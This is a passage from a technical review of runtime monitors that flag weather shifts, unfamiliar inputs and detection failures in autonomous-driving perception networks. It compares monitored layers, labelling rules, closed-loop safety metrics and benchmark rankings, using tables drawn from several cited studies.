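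### Layers that predict missed objects

Several driving studies compare layers for monitors trained on labeled examples to predict whether the object detector has missed something in the frame. Such a monitor can predict misses even when there is no shift, for example by responding to crowded streets, where a detector has more objects to miss. The best layer for predicting misses therefore isn't necessarily the best one for detecting a shift such as fog.

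Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, tested lidar detectors. Earlier work on camera images had mostly used the last backbone layer, and they suspected that it would serve lidar poorly because point clouds are so sparse. In their detectors, far less than 1% of the activations were above zero. They trained the same type of monitor on the point cloud after its first processing step, on a middle layer, on the last layer, and on all three joined together. The columns for KITTI and nuScenes give AUROC for separating frames with a missed object from frames without one. The last two columns give the monitor's computing cost per frame on KITTI:

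| Monitor's input | KITTI | nuScenes | Billion operations | CPU time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processed point cloud | 0.842 | 0.920 | 36.3 | 54 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 3.7 | 9 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.6 | 5 ms |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.6 | 5 ms |

Both earlier inputs beat the last layer on both datasets. The processed point cloud takes a lot of computation because its grid has a much higher resolution, and the middle layer gives about the same AUROC with a tenth of the operations. The combination takes little computation because Yatbaz and colleagues shrank the larger grids to the size of the smallest before joining them, which loses some detail.

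An older method, which reduces the last layer's grids to their means, maxima and standard deviations, had an AUROC of only 0.600 on KITTI and 0.732 on nuScenes. Its simpler classifier may explain part of the gap between these scores and those in the table, but that gap is far larger than the difference between any two layers in the table. The way a monitor condenses a layer can therefore matter more than the choice of layer.

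This may explain why later studies disagree about the earliest layers. *TRIM*, by three of the same four researchers, summarises each activation grid with five statistics and follows them over several frames. On nuScenes, it reached an AUROC of 0.661 using only the first backbone block, 0.694 using only the second, and 0.637 using only the neck, which merges features from different scales. Using the first two blocks together gave 0.704, but adding the neck lowered this to 0.692. A missed pedestrian affects only a few cells of a large early grid, so a summary of the whole grid may hide it. Fog affects nearly every cell, so averaging should harm a weather monitor less.

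*TRIM* compared the layers on the test scenes, and its headline result is the pair of blocks that scored highest. The pair beat all three layers together by only 0.012, and the published error margins cover different random seeds but not a different choice of scenes. There is better evidence that the neck is weak, since it scored lowest on its own and reduced the AUROC when added to either the second block or the pair.

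Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, let the monitor learn how much weight to give each layer. Their paper, from June 2026, covers camera-based detectors whose backbone has four layers (again, blocks). The method averages every activation grid, converts the four resulting vectors to the same length and passes them to a small attention module. This module assigns a weight to each layer and feeds the combined features to a classifier, which predicts whether the detector has missed an object. Keser and Knoll compared it with two monitors that read only the last layer, one of which first sets weak activations to zero. These are the AUROC values:

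| Dataset and detector | Last layer | Last layer, weak activations removed | LFA, four layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.805 |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead varies. On BDD100K with DETR, a monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores reached 0.798, almost as high as LFA. On KITTI with DETR, LFA had a better AUROC than both last-layer monitors, but at its operating threshold it missed 21% of the frames with an error, compared with 6% for each of them. Keser and Knoll attribute the higher miss rate to the small number of error frames, because DETR is accurate on KITTI.

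With Faster R-CNN, the learned weight was highest for layer 2 on KITTI (0.50) and layer 3 on BDD100K (0.67), and almost zero for layer 1 on both datasets. Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD100K's varied weather and lighting make the later, more abstract features more dependable. That would make sense for predicting missed objects, because features that change with minor differences in weather add noise. The same sensitivity could help a shift monitor.

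Using several layers may matter more than how they are weighted. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, Keser and Knoll replaced the learned weights with a plain average, and AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.820, still above the last layer's 0.793. The weights made more difference at the operating threshold, where the monitor missed 20% of the error frames with learned weights and 28% with the average. But learning the weights requires frames labeled with the detector's mistakes, and a shift monitor fitted only on normal frames has no such labels.

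### No layer is best for every shift

Even for a single network, the best layer to monitor depends on the shift. When Lee and colleagues corrupted both known and unknown classes, Gaussian noise made the two groups harder to separate in the late layers, while defocus blur made them harder to separate in the early layers. Single-layer versions of their method sometimes beat the version that averages all layers, but failed badly under other corruptions.

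Karmacharya and colleagues also found that the best layer varied by dataset. With their method, the final layer was best for ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings and other renditions of familiar classes, and for a set of unknown classes. Earlier layers were better for the common corruptions and for close-up photographs of textures. ImageNet-R is a covariate shift, so early layers are not always best for covariate shift. A drawing of a car changes its shape and shading as well as its fine texture, which may be why the shift is still detectable in the final layer.

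The case for intermediate layers is weaker when the OOD images show unknown content. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven families of pre-trained image models, with ImageNet as the ID set and photographs of plants, animals, scenes and textures as OOD sets. The final layer was the best single layer for most models, but combining it with others helped some, especially CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. The largest gains came from combining three to six well-chosen layers, and adding more layers often brought redundancy or noise.

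The best layer combinations were fairly consistent for one ID dataset but very different for another, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues concluded that no fixed subset of layers works everywhere. A car maker that retrains its perception network on data from a new region would therefore have to recheck its choice of layers, even if the architecture stays the same.

### Choosing sensitive layers in advance

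Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to identify good layers from the network's structure before any testing. Their monitor, *SAFE*, looks for unknown objects, such as an animal that a detector has boxed as a car, and scores each detected object rather than the whole frame. It reads four layers of a ResNet-50 backbone that combine two structural features.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Information that the block would remove can then still get through, and different inputs are less likely to end up with the same activations. Batch normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed on the training data. If a training feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an ordinary value of 12 becomes 1, while an unusual value of 20 becomes 5. Unfamiliar input can therefore produce abnormally large activations.

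Wilson and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the features of ordinary objects from those of the same objects after an adversarial attack, so they needed no real OOD images. They compared their four layers with other selections, using everyday photographs from PASCAL-VOC as the ID set. The table gives FPR95 on objects from two OOD sets:

| Layers read | OpenImages | MS-COCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
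| 1 at random | 69% | 83% |
| 4 at random | 78% | 84% |
| 16 at random | 66% | 76% |
| 12 with residual connections | 25% | 48% |
| All 60 | 27% | 49% |
| The 4 chosen layers | 20% | 47% |

Four layers picked for a stated reason did better than sixteen picked at random from the other layers, which is good evidence that the choice was not luck. Their advantage over using all 60 is less certain, because on MS-COCO the four layers had a better (lower) FPR95 but a slightly worse AUROC (0.80 against 0.81).

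SAFE also performed well with BDD100K as the ID set. With the same backbone, its FPR95 was 16% on OpenImages and 33% on MS-COCO. Those tests still measure only the detection of unknown objects. Cheng and colleagues likewise chose layers close to the output for their 2018 monitor, to record whether high-level features were present. A team worried about fog would need to repeat the layer comparison on weather shifts before copying either choice.

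### Fair ways to select or combine layers

Shafaei and colleagues advise tuning on one OOD set and testing on another, and the most direct remedy is to choose the layer the same way. A tester might compare layers on noise, blur and brightness, choose one, and then test it on fog, rain and night. If only a few shifts are available, the tester can hold out each one in turn, choose the layer on the others, test it on the held-out shift and average the results. Some of the shifted data must then be used to choose the layer, and the scores will usually be lower than if the tester picked the best layer for each test. But an operator can't tune a monitor on weather the fleet hasn't met yet, so the lower score is more relevant.

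Selection is also possible with normal data alone. Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed each candidate combination's scores on unlabeled ID images, sorted them into a histogram and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ p_b · log p_b

Here p_b is the share of images in bin b. They chose the combination with the lowest entropy, reasoning that tightly clustered scores for normal images leave more room to separate the rest. With one version of CLIP, this reduced average FPR95 from 42% for the final layer alone to 31%, but on one of the four OOD sets it rose from 37% to 46%. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection, since a score that was the same for every image would have zero entropy and detect nothing.

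Reporting every layer, as Christidis and colleagues do in their table, lets readers see for themselves how much the result depends on the choice of layer. For a simple distance score this takes little extra computation, because one pass through the network yields the activations of all layers. It takes much more when each layer needs its own trained model. Christidis and colleagues trained five translators for 200 epochs each, and Karmacharya and colleagues describe training a separate autoencoder per layer as resource-intensive. Even with the full table, testers have to name the layer they would deploy, because the car needs a single decision.

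A monitor can combine scores from several layers instead of relying on one, but raw scores from different layers can have very different scales. Suppose normal frames score 10 on average in layer A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 100 in layer B, with a standard deviation of 30. A foggy frame scores 14 in A and 85 in B. Its plain average is 49.5, below the normal average of 55, so it looks more familiar than a typical normal frame. If the tester first subtracts each layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the two scores become 2 and −0.5. Their average is 0.75, above the normal average of 0, so the foggy frame is correctly scored as more unusual than a typical normal frame.

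Karmacharya and colleagues compared an equal average of the layers with several alternatives, such as giving more weight to later layers or taking only the most extreme score. Some alternatives did better on one type of shift, but choosing between them requires knowing about the shift or having samples that resemble the test data. They found that the equal average was a robust default. Adding intermediate layers improved their method and a nearest-neighbor detector, but sometimes worsened a detector based on a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

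Combining layers also adds computation at runtime. An early layer's large grid takes more computation to process, as the lidar results show, and in a design like SAFE the number of weights in the added classifier can grow with the square of the number of layers. Guglielmo and Masana also tried retraining the network so that every hidden layer separates normal from shifted images. This improved detection of very different images but lowered accuracy on normal ones from 82.3% to 78.2%, a loss that outweighs the gain for a perception network in a car.

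Even with a plain average, the tester has to decide which layers to include. Trying many subsets on the test frames and reporting the best inflates the result, just as it does when choosing a single layer. There are also more candidates to choose from, since three layers allow 7 subsets and twelve allow 4,095. The tester therefore has to choose the subset before the final test begins.

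## How the monitored task changes the result

A monitor's test result depends on the task its network performs, because the same weather can ruin performance on one perception task and barely affect another. The result also depends on the rule the tester uses to decide which frames should set off an alarm.

### Six tasks in the same weather

Sun and colleagues trained one network for each of six tasks on SHIFT's clear daytime frames and tested it in other conditions. The percentages give the change from clear daytime:

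| Task and metric | Clear day | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic segmentation, mIoU | 83.6 | 79.4 (−5%) | 62.4 (−25%) | 54.6 (−35%) | 60.8 (−27%) | 42.8 (−49%) |
| Instance segmentation, mAP | 39.3 | 34.0 (−13%) | 18.7 (−52%) | 35.0 (−11%) | 30.7 (−22%) | 13.1 (−67%) |
| Object detection, mAP | 46.9 | 41.1 (−12%) | 21.0 (−55%) | 41.3 (−12%) | 37.3 (−20%) | 15.4 (−67%) |
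| Object tracking, MOTA | 56.2 | 46.2 (−18%) | 25.0 (−56%) | 41.9 (−25%) | 44.7 (−20%) | 16.5 (−71%) |
| Depth estimation, error | 9.6 | 8.9 (−7%) | 12.0 (+25%) | 10.3 (+7%) | 19.7 (+105%) | 27.9 (+191%) |
| Optical flow, error in pixels | 2.26 | 2.35 (+4%) | 2.60 (+15%) | 2.43 (+8%) | 4.17 (+85%) | 8.85 (+292%) |

In the first four rows, higher is better. mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. Instance segmentation outlines each object separately, and optical flow is the motion of every pixel between two frames.

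Rain lowers the segmentation network's score by 35%, from 83.6 to 54.6, but the detector's by only 12%. Fog lowers the detector's score more, by 55%, compared with 25% for segmentation. Depth error barely changes in rain but nearly triples at night. The percentages are best compared within a row, because mIoU and mAP can fall by at most 100%, while an error can grow without limit.

A few networks improved under a shift. Depth error was lower under overcast skies than clear ones, and the detector scored slightly better under partial cloud (47.4) than in full sun.

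Each task had its own network, so the differences between rows don't come from the tasks alone. The networks for object detection and instance segmentation have closely related designs, and they lost nearly the same share in every condition. The large effect of rain on segmentation may come from wet roads, since a segmentation network has to label the road surface and a detector can ignore it. The simulator may also explain part of the effect, because the same type of network's confidence behaved very differently in SHIFT's rain and in real rain.

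A benchmark that labels every rainy frame OOD therefore groups together shifts that are minor for one task and serious for another. Rain harms the detector about as much as an overcast sky, which a tester might well leave in the ID set, but it is the worst daytime condition in the table for the segmentation network. Monitors on the two networks could both reach an AUROC of 0.95 on rain, even though the rain they detect causes a serious loss only in segmentation.

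Rain harms segmentation more than dusk does, but dusk doubles the depth error while rain hardly changes it. A monitor that computes its novelty score from one general-purpose model gives a frame the same score for both tasks, so it can rank rain and dusk correctly for only one of them. Monitors that read each task's own network could in principle rank them correctly for both.

### Four rules for labelling a frame

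Testers use at least four rules to decide which frames a monitor should flag:

| The monitor should flag a frame if | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- |
| The condition changed | The frame's weather tag or source dataset |
| The task metric fell below a limit | The network's output and the true labels, for one frame or a short window |
| The network missed an object | The network's boxes and every true box |
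| The simulated car went on to fail | A drive in a simulator, with the time of each failure |

Under the first rule, the tester doesn't need to run the perception network, so the labels are the same for every task and every network. Most of the results on simulated weather, corruptions and foreign datasets use this rule. Guérin and colleagues simulated a monitor that follows the rule perfectly and compared its alarms with the errors of image classifiers. With unknown classes as the OOD set, the monitor still missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. With brightened, blurred or pixelated images as the OOD set, it missed a larger share, and many of its alarms were for images the classifier got right.

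The second rule comes from work on deployed object detectors. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020) introduced the idea of predicting a detector's mAP while it runs and raising an alert when the predicted mAP falls below a critical limit. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) set the limit at 0.4 and counted any window of frames with a lower mAP as positive.

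To compute average precision for one class, the tester sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and records the precision each time a box matches a true object. Average precision is the mean of these values over all true objects, counting each missed object as zero. The tester then averages over the classes to get mean average precision (mAP), which can hide a missed object. Suppose a frame contains six cars and one pedestrian, and the detector finds every car, misses the pedestrian and adds no false boxes. Average precision is 1 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, so mAP is 0.5. If the minimum acceptable mAP is 0.4, the frame counts as acceptable.

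A frame can also fall below the limit when the detector has missed nothing. For example, if a frame contains one car and the detector finds it but gives two false boxes a higher confidence, precision at the car is 1/3.

Keser and Knoll chose the third rule because per-class averaging can hide a missed object. They match each predicted box to the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. If any true box is left unmatched, the whole frame counts as an error. The rule is strict about position, since a box of the right size shifted sideways by more than a third of its width has an IoU below 0.5, and the object counts as missed. Missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a pedestrian in the lane, and false boxes are not counted.

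### The same scores under three labels

Take eight frames, four clear and four rainy, with these novelty scores:

| Frame | Novelty score | Rain | Segmentation below its limit | Missed object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
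| 8 | 8 | yes | yes | no |

With rain as the label, every positive frame scores higher than every negative one, so AUROC is 1. With the segmentation label, three positive and five negative frames form 15 pairs. The positive frame scores higher in every pair except frames 5 and 6, so AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93. With the missed-object label, two positive and six negative frames form 12 pairs. Frame 3 scores higher than two of the negative frames and frame 7 scores higher than five, so AUROC is 7/12, or 0.58.

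Changing the failure threshold while keeping the same rule has a smaller effect, at least in the one driving study that reports it. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) monitored a network that maps the surrounding lanes from camera images. They matched predicted lanes to true ones and called a frame a failure if the matched lanes were more than 0.5 metres off on average. They chose this label over a per-frame version of average precision because the latter mixes missed lanes, false lanes, confidence ranking and geometric accuracy.

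Advani and colleagues then kept the monitors' scores fixed and raised the failure limit from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, which cut the share of failing frames from 80% to 14%. The AUROC varied between 0.703 and 0.781 for a monitor trained on failure labels, and between 0.653 and 0.737 for a novelty score fitted without them. Advani and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal doesn't depend on one particular limit, which is fair, since both monitors stayed well above chance. But each AUROC still varied by about 0.08, which is more than the lead Keser and Knoll's method had over any last-layer monitor.

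These results exclude frames in which no predicted lane came close enough to a true one to count as a match, because without a match there is no distance to measure. A network that misses every lane in a snowstorm would therefore have no failures counted under this label.

A label can also favour a particular kind of monitor. Advani and colleagues ran a second test on a planning network and labelled a frame a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres off. A monitor trained on the planner's internal features had an AUROC of 0.868. One that received only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. The label is calculated partly from the planned path, which gives the second monitor an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with labels that require information this monitor lacked, such as the distance to other road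 users and contact with the road's edge. Adding the internal features to the simpler monitor again brought no statistically clear improvement, so the overlap between the label and the monitor's input doesn't fully explain the result.

### Where each detector stops meeting its requirement

The second rule can also label whole weather conditions. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (November 2026), Li, Cao and colleagues mapped the combinations of weather and light in which a given detector still performs well enough. They edited all 7,481 labelled KITTI images to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at up to nine levels and up to three at a time, which gave 4,201 settings. At full strength, their fog is as dense as the thickest in FogDrive.

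For each setting, Li and colleagues ran the frozen detector on every edited image, added up the correct detections, false boxes and missed vehicles, and computed a single F1 score from the totals. A setting passes if F1 is at least 0.65. They chose this limit because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached on the clear images.

| Detector | F1 on clear images | Settings passed, of 4,201 | F1 in fog at half strength and full low light |
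| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 | 0.667 |

The three detectors perform the same task on the same images, but their results don't all agree in 62.5% of the settings. In the last column, a mixture of fog and darkness, only YOLO11s fails, although it is the best detector in clear weather. A tester who labels settings by performance would count this one as shifted for YOLO11s and normal for the other two, although the margins are small.

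Part of the disagreement comes from applying the same limit to every detector. RT-DETR-L starts only 0.049 above that limit, so mild weather is enough to push it below, and a limit of 0.70 would fail it even on clear images. The detectors also differ in how they respond to fog relative to darkness. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's, 34.5% of the decisions were wrong, compared with 0.95% for the detector's own boundary. Correcting for the difference in the detectors' overall performance, with the same total number of tests, still left 12.3% wrong.

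Measuring every combination takes many tests, since three factors at nine levels each give 729 settings. Li and colleagues measured a few settings first and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates F1 at the untested settings along with the uncertainty of each estimate. They then tested the candidate setting expected to settle the most pass-or-fail decisions across the grid, and repeated this until few decisions remained uncertain. For three factors, this took about 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones were misclassified when testing stopped.

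The label applies to a whole set of images, so it doesn't determine what a monitor should do with any one of them. A setting can pass even if the detector misses every vehicle in some frames, because the count is pooled across frames. Li and colleagues also predicted boundaries for single new frames from visually similar frames on the same drive. These predictions were correct for 77.8% of the weather settings with no tests on the new frame and for 82.0% after four tests. All the weather was created by editing images, and it is still unknown whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

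### Labels from a simulated crash

A perception error may have no consequences, but a series of small ones can run a car off the road. The fourth rule therefore starts from the outcome of a drive. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, with a network that turns each camera image into a steering angle. The network drove laps in sunshine, its training condition, and then in rain, fog, snow and darkness. Deliberately damaged versions of the network, such as ones trained on wrong labels, also drove laps in sunshine. The cars failed 349 times, about two-thirds of them with damaged networks.

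The simulator marks every frame as on or off the track. For each failure, Stocco and colleagues discarded the off-track frames and looked at a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds before the car left the track. An alarm in the window counted as a correct prediction, and silence counted as a miss. They counted false alarms on sunny laps driven by the undamaged network. Then they computed

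F3 = 10 · precision · recall / (9 · precision + recall)

The F3 score weights recall far more heavily than precision. A monitor with 25% precision and 100% recall gets an F3 of 77%, while one with 100% precision and 25% recall gets 27%.

Their monitor, ThirdEye, computes how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle and tracks how this map changes from frame to frame. They compared it with SelfOracle, an older monitor that uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder on the camera image. Two years later, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested both monitors again on the same three groups of laps. They added ensembles, which are several copies of the steering network trained from different random starting points. The more the copies disagree about the angle, the higher the score.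 These are the averages over all laps and window positions, in percent:

| Monitor | 2022 precision | 2022 recall | 2022 F3 | 2024 precision | 2024 recall | 2024 F3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfOracle | 31 | 86 | 57 | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 44 | 99 | 85 | 24 | 88 | 66 |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | – | – | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | – | – | – | 96 | 94 | 94 |

ThirdEye did much better than SelfOracle in 2022 but worse in 2024. The 2022 study used a fixed window of 15 frames, which didn't always last one second because the laps were recorded on computers with different frame rates. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues calculated the window from each lap's real frame rate and counted 265 failures instead of 349. They attribute the changed results to the new window, but the thresholds changed too. In 2022, both monitors had a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. In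 2024, each monitor got the threshold that worked best for it, which was 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensembles. The ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle therefore depends on test details unrelated to either monitor's design.

The result also depends on the time between the window and the failure. In the laps with milder weather, the ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one or two seconds ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead.

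In the weather laps, this rule is similar to the first one, because every positive window comes from bad weather and every negative one from sunshine. A foggy stretch that the car drives through without failing belongs to neither group, so a monitor that only recognised bad weather would get a perfect score. The laps with damaged networks avoid this problem because they are all sunny. On those laps in the 2024 test, SelfOracle's recall was 82% one second before the failure and 41% three seconds before. It uses only the camera image, which looks normal until the car begins to drift. ThirdEye, which reads data from the steering network, still had 91% recall at three seconds.

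*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a related label that doesn't require an actual crash. For 117 hazardous or unusual scenes, annotators marked whether a planned path would create a hazard if the car followed it. SelfOracle is still one of the baselines.

### Hazard removed and availability lost

Closed-loop tests also reveal the cost of an alarm, which AUROC leaves out. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics for this. The tester gives each frame a safety value and a mission value, and averages three differences over the test:

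- Safety Gain is the safety value with the monitor minus the value without it.
- Residual Hazard is the safety value under perfect perception minus the value with the monitor.
- Availability Cost is the mission value without the monitor minus the value with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the car without a monitor. If the label is "the network made an error", Safety Gain is the share of frames with an error that the monitor caught, Residual Hazard is the share with an error it missed, and Availability Cost is the share of correct frames it rejected.

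Guerin and colleagues applied the metrics to an emergency braking system in CARLA. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars while smoke, rain, noise or some other disturbance degrades the image. The monitor watches for a loss of contrast and for boxes that appear implausibly suddenly, and any alarm stops the car. They scored the same monitor twice, over 53 simulated runs:

| What counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
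| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and rejected few good frames when judged by the first label. Judged by the second, it prevented half of the accidents, but the share of frames in which the car was moving fell by 80 percentage points.

The two costs differ so much because a false alarm loses one frame under the first label but ends the drive in the simulation. If false alarms were independent and affected 6.5% of frames, the first false alarm would come, on average, about 15 frames into a 220-frame run. The second cost also depends on the assumption that a stopped car never moves off again. If the car resumed driving after a few seconds, it would lose less time, and the same alarms would produce a lower Availability Cost.

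Dario and colleagues used the same metrics for their runway monitors. On ordinary test images, the hazard without a monitor was 0.202. Combining the operational-domain and out-of-distribution monitors gave a Safety Gain of 0.074, or 37% of that hazard, with an Availability Cost of 0.275. When they added an out-of-model-scope monitor, the system correctly rejected about half of the error sources, and the Availability Cost rose only to about 0.3.

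## Whether the different kinds of test agree

A monitor that recognises synthetic fog may not recognise real rain, a foreign city or a crate in the road. Most studies can't show whether it does, because each one tests its own monitors on its own shifted sets. Keser and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is more informative because they tested the same monitors on twelve OOD sets, some synthetic and some real.

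### The same monitors on twelve shifted sets

Each monitor combines a pre-trained image model with a method for scoring the model's features. Keser and colleagues tried 19 backbones from four families. The families are CLIP, trained on images paired with text; DINO and DINOv2, trained on images alone; and Grounding DINO, trained to find objects named in a text prompt.

The simplest of the five scoring methods averages the cosine similarity between the frame and every training frame. The most elaborate is a normalizing flow, a network that learns an invertible function g which turns the training features into a standard normal distribution. The density of a feature vector f is then

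p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J(f)|

N is the standard normal density, and J holds the derivatives of g, which correct for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. Suppose there is only one feature, normally distributed in the training data with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Then g(f) = (f − 10)/2, and the correction is 1/2. A frame with f = 12 maps to 1 and has a density of 0.121. A frame with f = 18 maps to 4 and has a density of about 0.00007. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of the density, so it is 2.1 for the first frame and 9.6 for the second.

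The table gives FPR95 for one backbone from each family, always with a normalizing flow. The real weather comes from ACDC.

| Shifted set | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light synthetic fog | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic rain | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
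| Objects inserted into Cityscapes images | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Real road hazards (Lost and Found) | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Real fog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Real night | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Real rain | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Real snow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Unusual road obstacles (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

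Grounding DINO is the best overall, although CLIP beats it on real fog, rain and snow. Keser and colleagues joined the features of Grounding DINO's last three layers, which may explain part of its lead. DINOv2 does worst on most of the sets, even though its training collection included Cityscapes and ACDC images. That exposure evidently didn't help, and it may have hurt if it made bad weather harder to distinguish from normal conditions.

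A monitor's score depends heavily on which version of the fog a tester uses. FPR95 falls from 0.36 in light fog to 0 in dense fog for Grounding DINO, and from 0.67 to 0.21 for CLIP. Keser and colleagues label the two strengths 0.05 and 0.2, but Foggy Cityscapes has no version with either value. They probably mean β = 0.005 and β = 0.02, with visibility of about 600 and 150 metres. If so, the light fog is the version that reduced the average precision of the detector tested by Michaelis and colleagues by only about a sixth, and it may be reasonable for a monitor to accept a third of these frames.

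### Rain on the lens and rain on the road

Grounding DINO's FPR95 is 0 on synthetic rain and 0.35 on real rain, and its AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.89. These results don't establish that synthetic rain is a poor substitute for real rain, because the two sets show different conditions. The synthetic set puts drops on the camera lens, while Keser and colleagues describe ACDC's rain images as showing wet roads and leftover moisture after the rain has passed. Real drops on the lens might be just as easy to detect as synthetic ones.

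Keser and colleagues conclude that the monitors may be more sensitive to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. This fits the results for Grounding DINO, which also detects lens flare well, but not those for CLIP. CLIP accepts 47% of the frames with flare and only 3% of the real snow frames, and it does better than Grounding DINO on wet roads.

Failing to detect wet roads matters for at least some tasks. In the SHIFT results, rain lowered a segmentation network's score by 35%, possibly because of the wet road surface. If a benchmark included only the result on synthetic rain, readers would not learn that the monitor accepts about a third of the frames with wet roads.

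### Perfect scores on Indian streets

Nearly every monitor in the table separates the Indian Driving Dataset from Cityscapes without error. Even DINOv2, which accepts 83% of the frames with light fog, does so. Keser and colleagues consider this separation unsurprising, because the Indian images contain both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions, so they lie further from the training data than images with only one kind of shift.

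That is probably part of the explanation, but the images also come from a different dataset, with different cameras. Lost and Found contains real hazards that Cityscapes lacks, filmed in German cities under similar conditions, and FPR95 there ranges from 0.16 to 0.59. Unfamiliar objects alone are therefore hard for these monitors to detect. Something about the wider scene or the camera makes the Indian images easy, but the test on those images can't show which. It also can't rank the monitors, since almost all of them have perfect scores.

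Keser and colleagues used the Indian images for a second and more demanding test. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, sorted the Indian images by the novelty score from Grounding DINO, and measured mIoU on the most familiar ones only:

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
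| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Performance rises at every step for all three networks, although the monitor has no access to any of them. This is better evidence of usefulness than the FPR95 of 0, because all the images in this test come from the same dataset, and a monitor that could only tell datasets apart would have no basis for ranking them. Keser and colleagues conclude that the monitor can identify inputs likely to cause errors.

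However, discarding three-quarters of the images raises mIoU by only 5.8 points for ResNet-50 and 4.1 for MobileNetV3. Mean class accuracy, the second metric, barely changes in the last step and falls slightly for two of the networks. The kept images may also show simpler streets. Sorting the images by a crude measure of clutter, such as the number of road users, would show how much of the gain requires a foundation model.

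The two tests also differ in how they decide which images to reject. The filter keeps a fixed share of the Indian images, whatever their scores, whereas a car would use a threshold chosen in advance. At the threshold behind the FPR95 of 0, the same monitor rejects practically every Indian image, including the familiar quarter, so the car's alarm would sound throughout the drive. Keser and colleagues acknowledge another simplification: removing an image amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable driver.

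### How closely the rankings match

A tester choosing between monitors needs to know whether the order on one set carries over to another. Rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if two tests put the monitors in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Keser and colleagues published FPR95 on the weather and object sets for two backbones from each family. With a normalizing flow as the score, those eight monitors give these rank correlations:

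| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Light and dense synthetic fog | 0.98 |
| Real fog and real rain | 0.95 |
| Real road hazards and inserted objects | 0.90 |
| Dense synthetic fog and synthetic rain | 0.88 |
| Dense synthetic fog and real fog | 0.60 |
| Synthetic rain and real rain | 0.16 |

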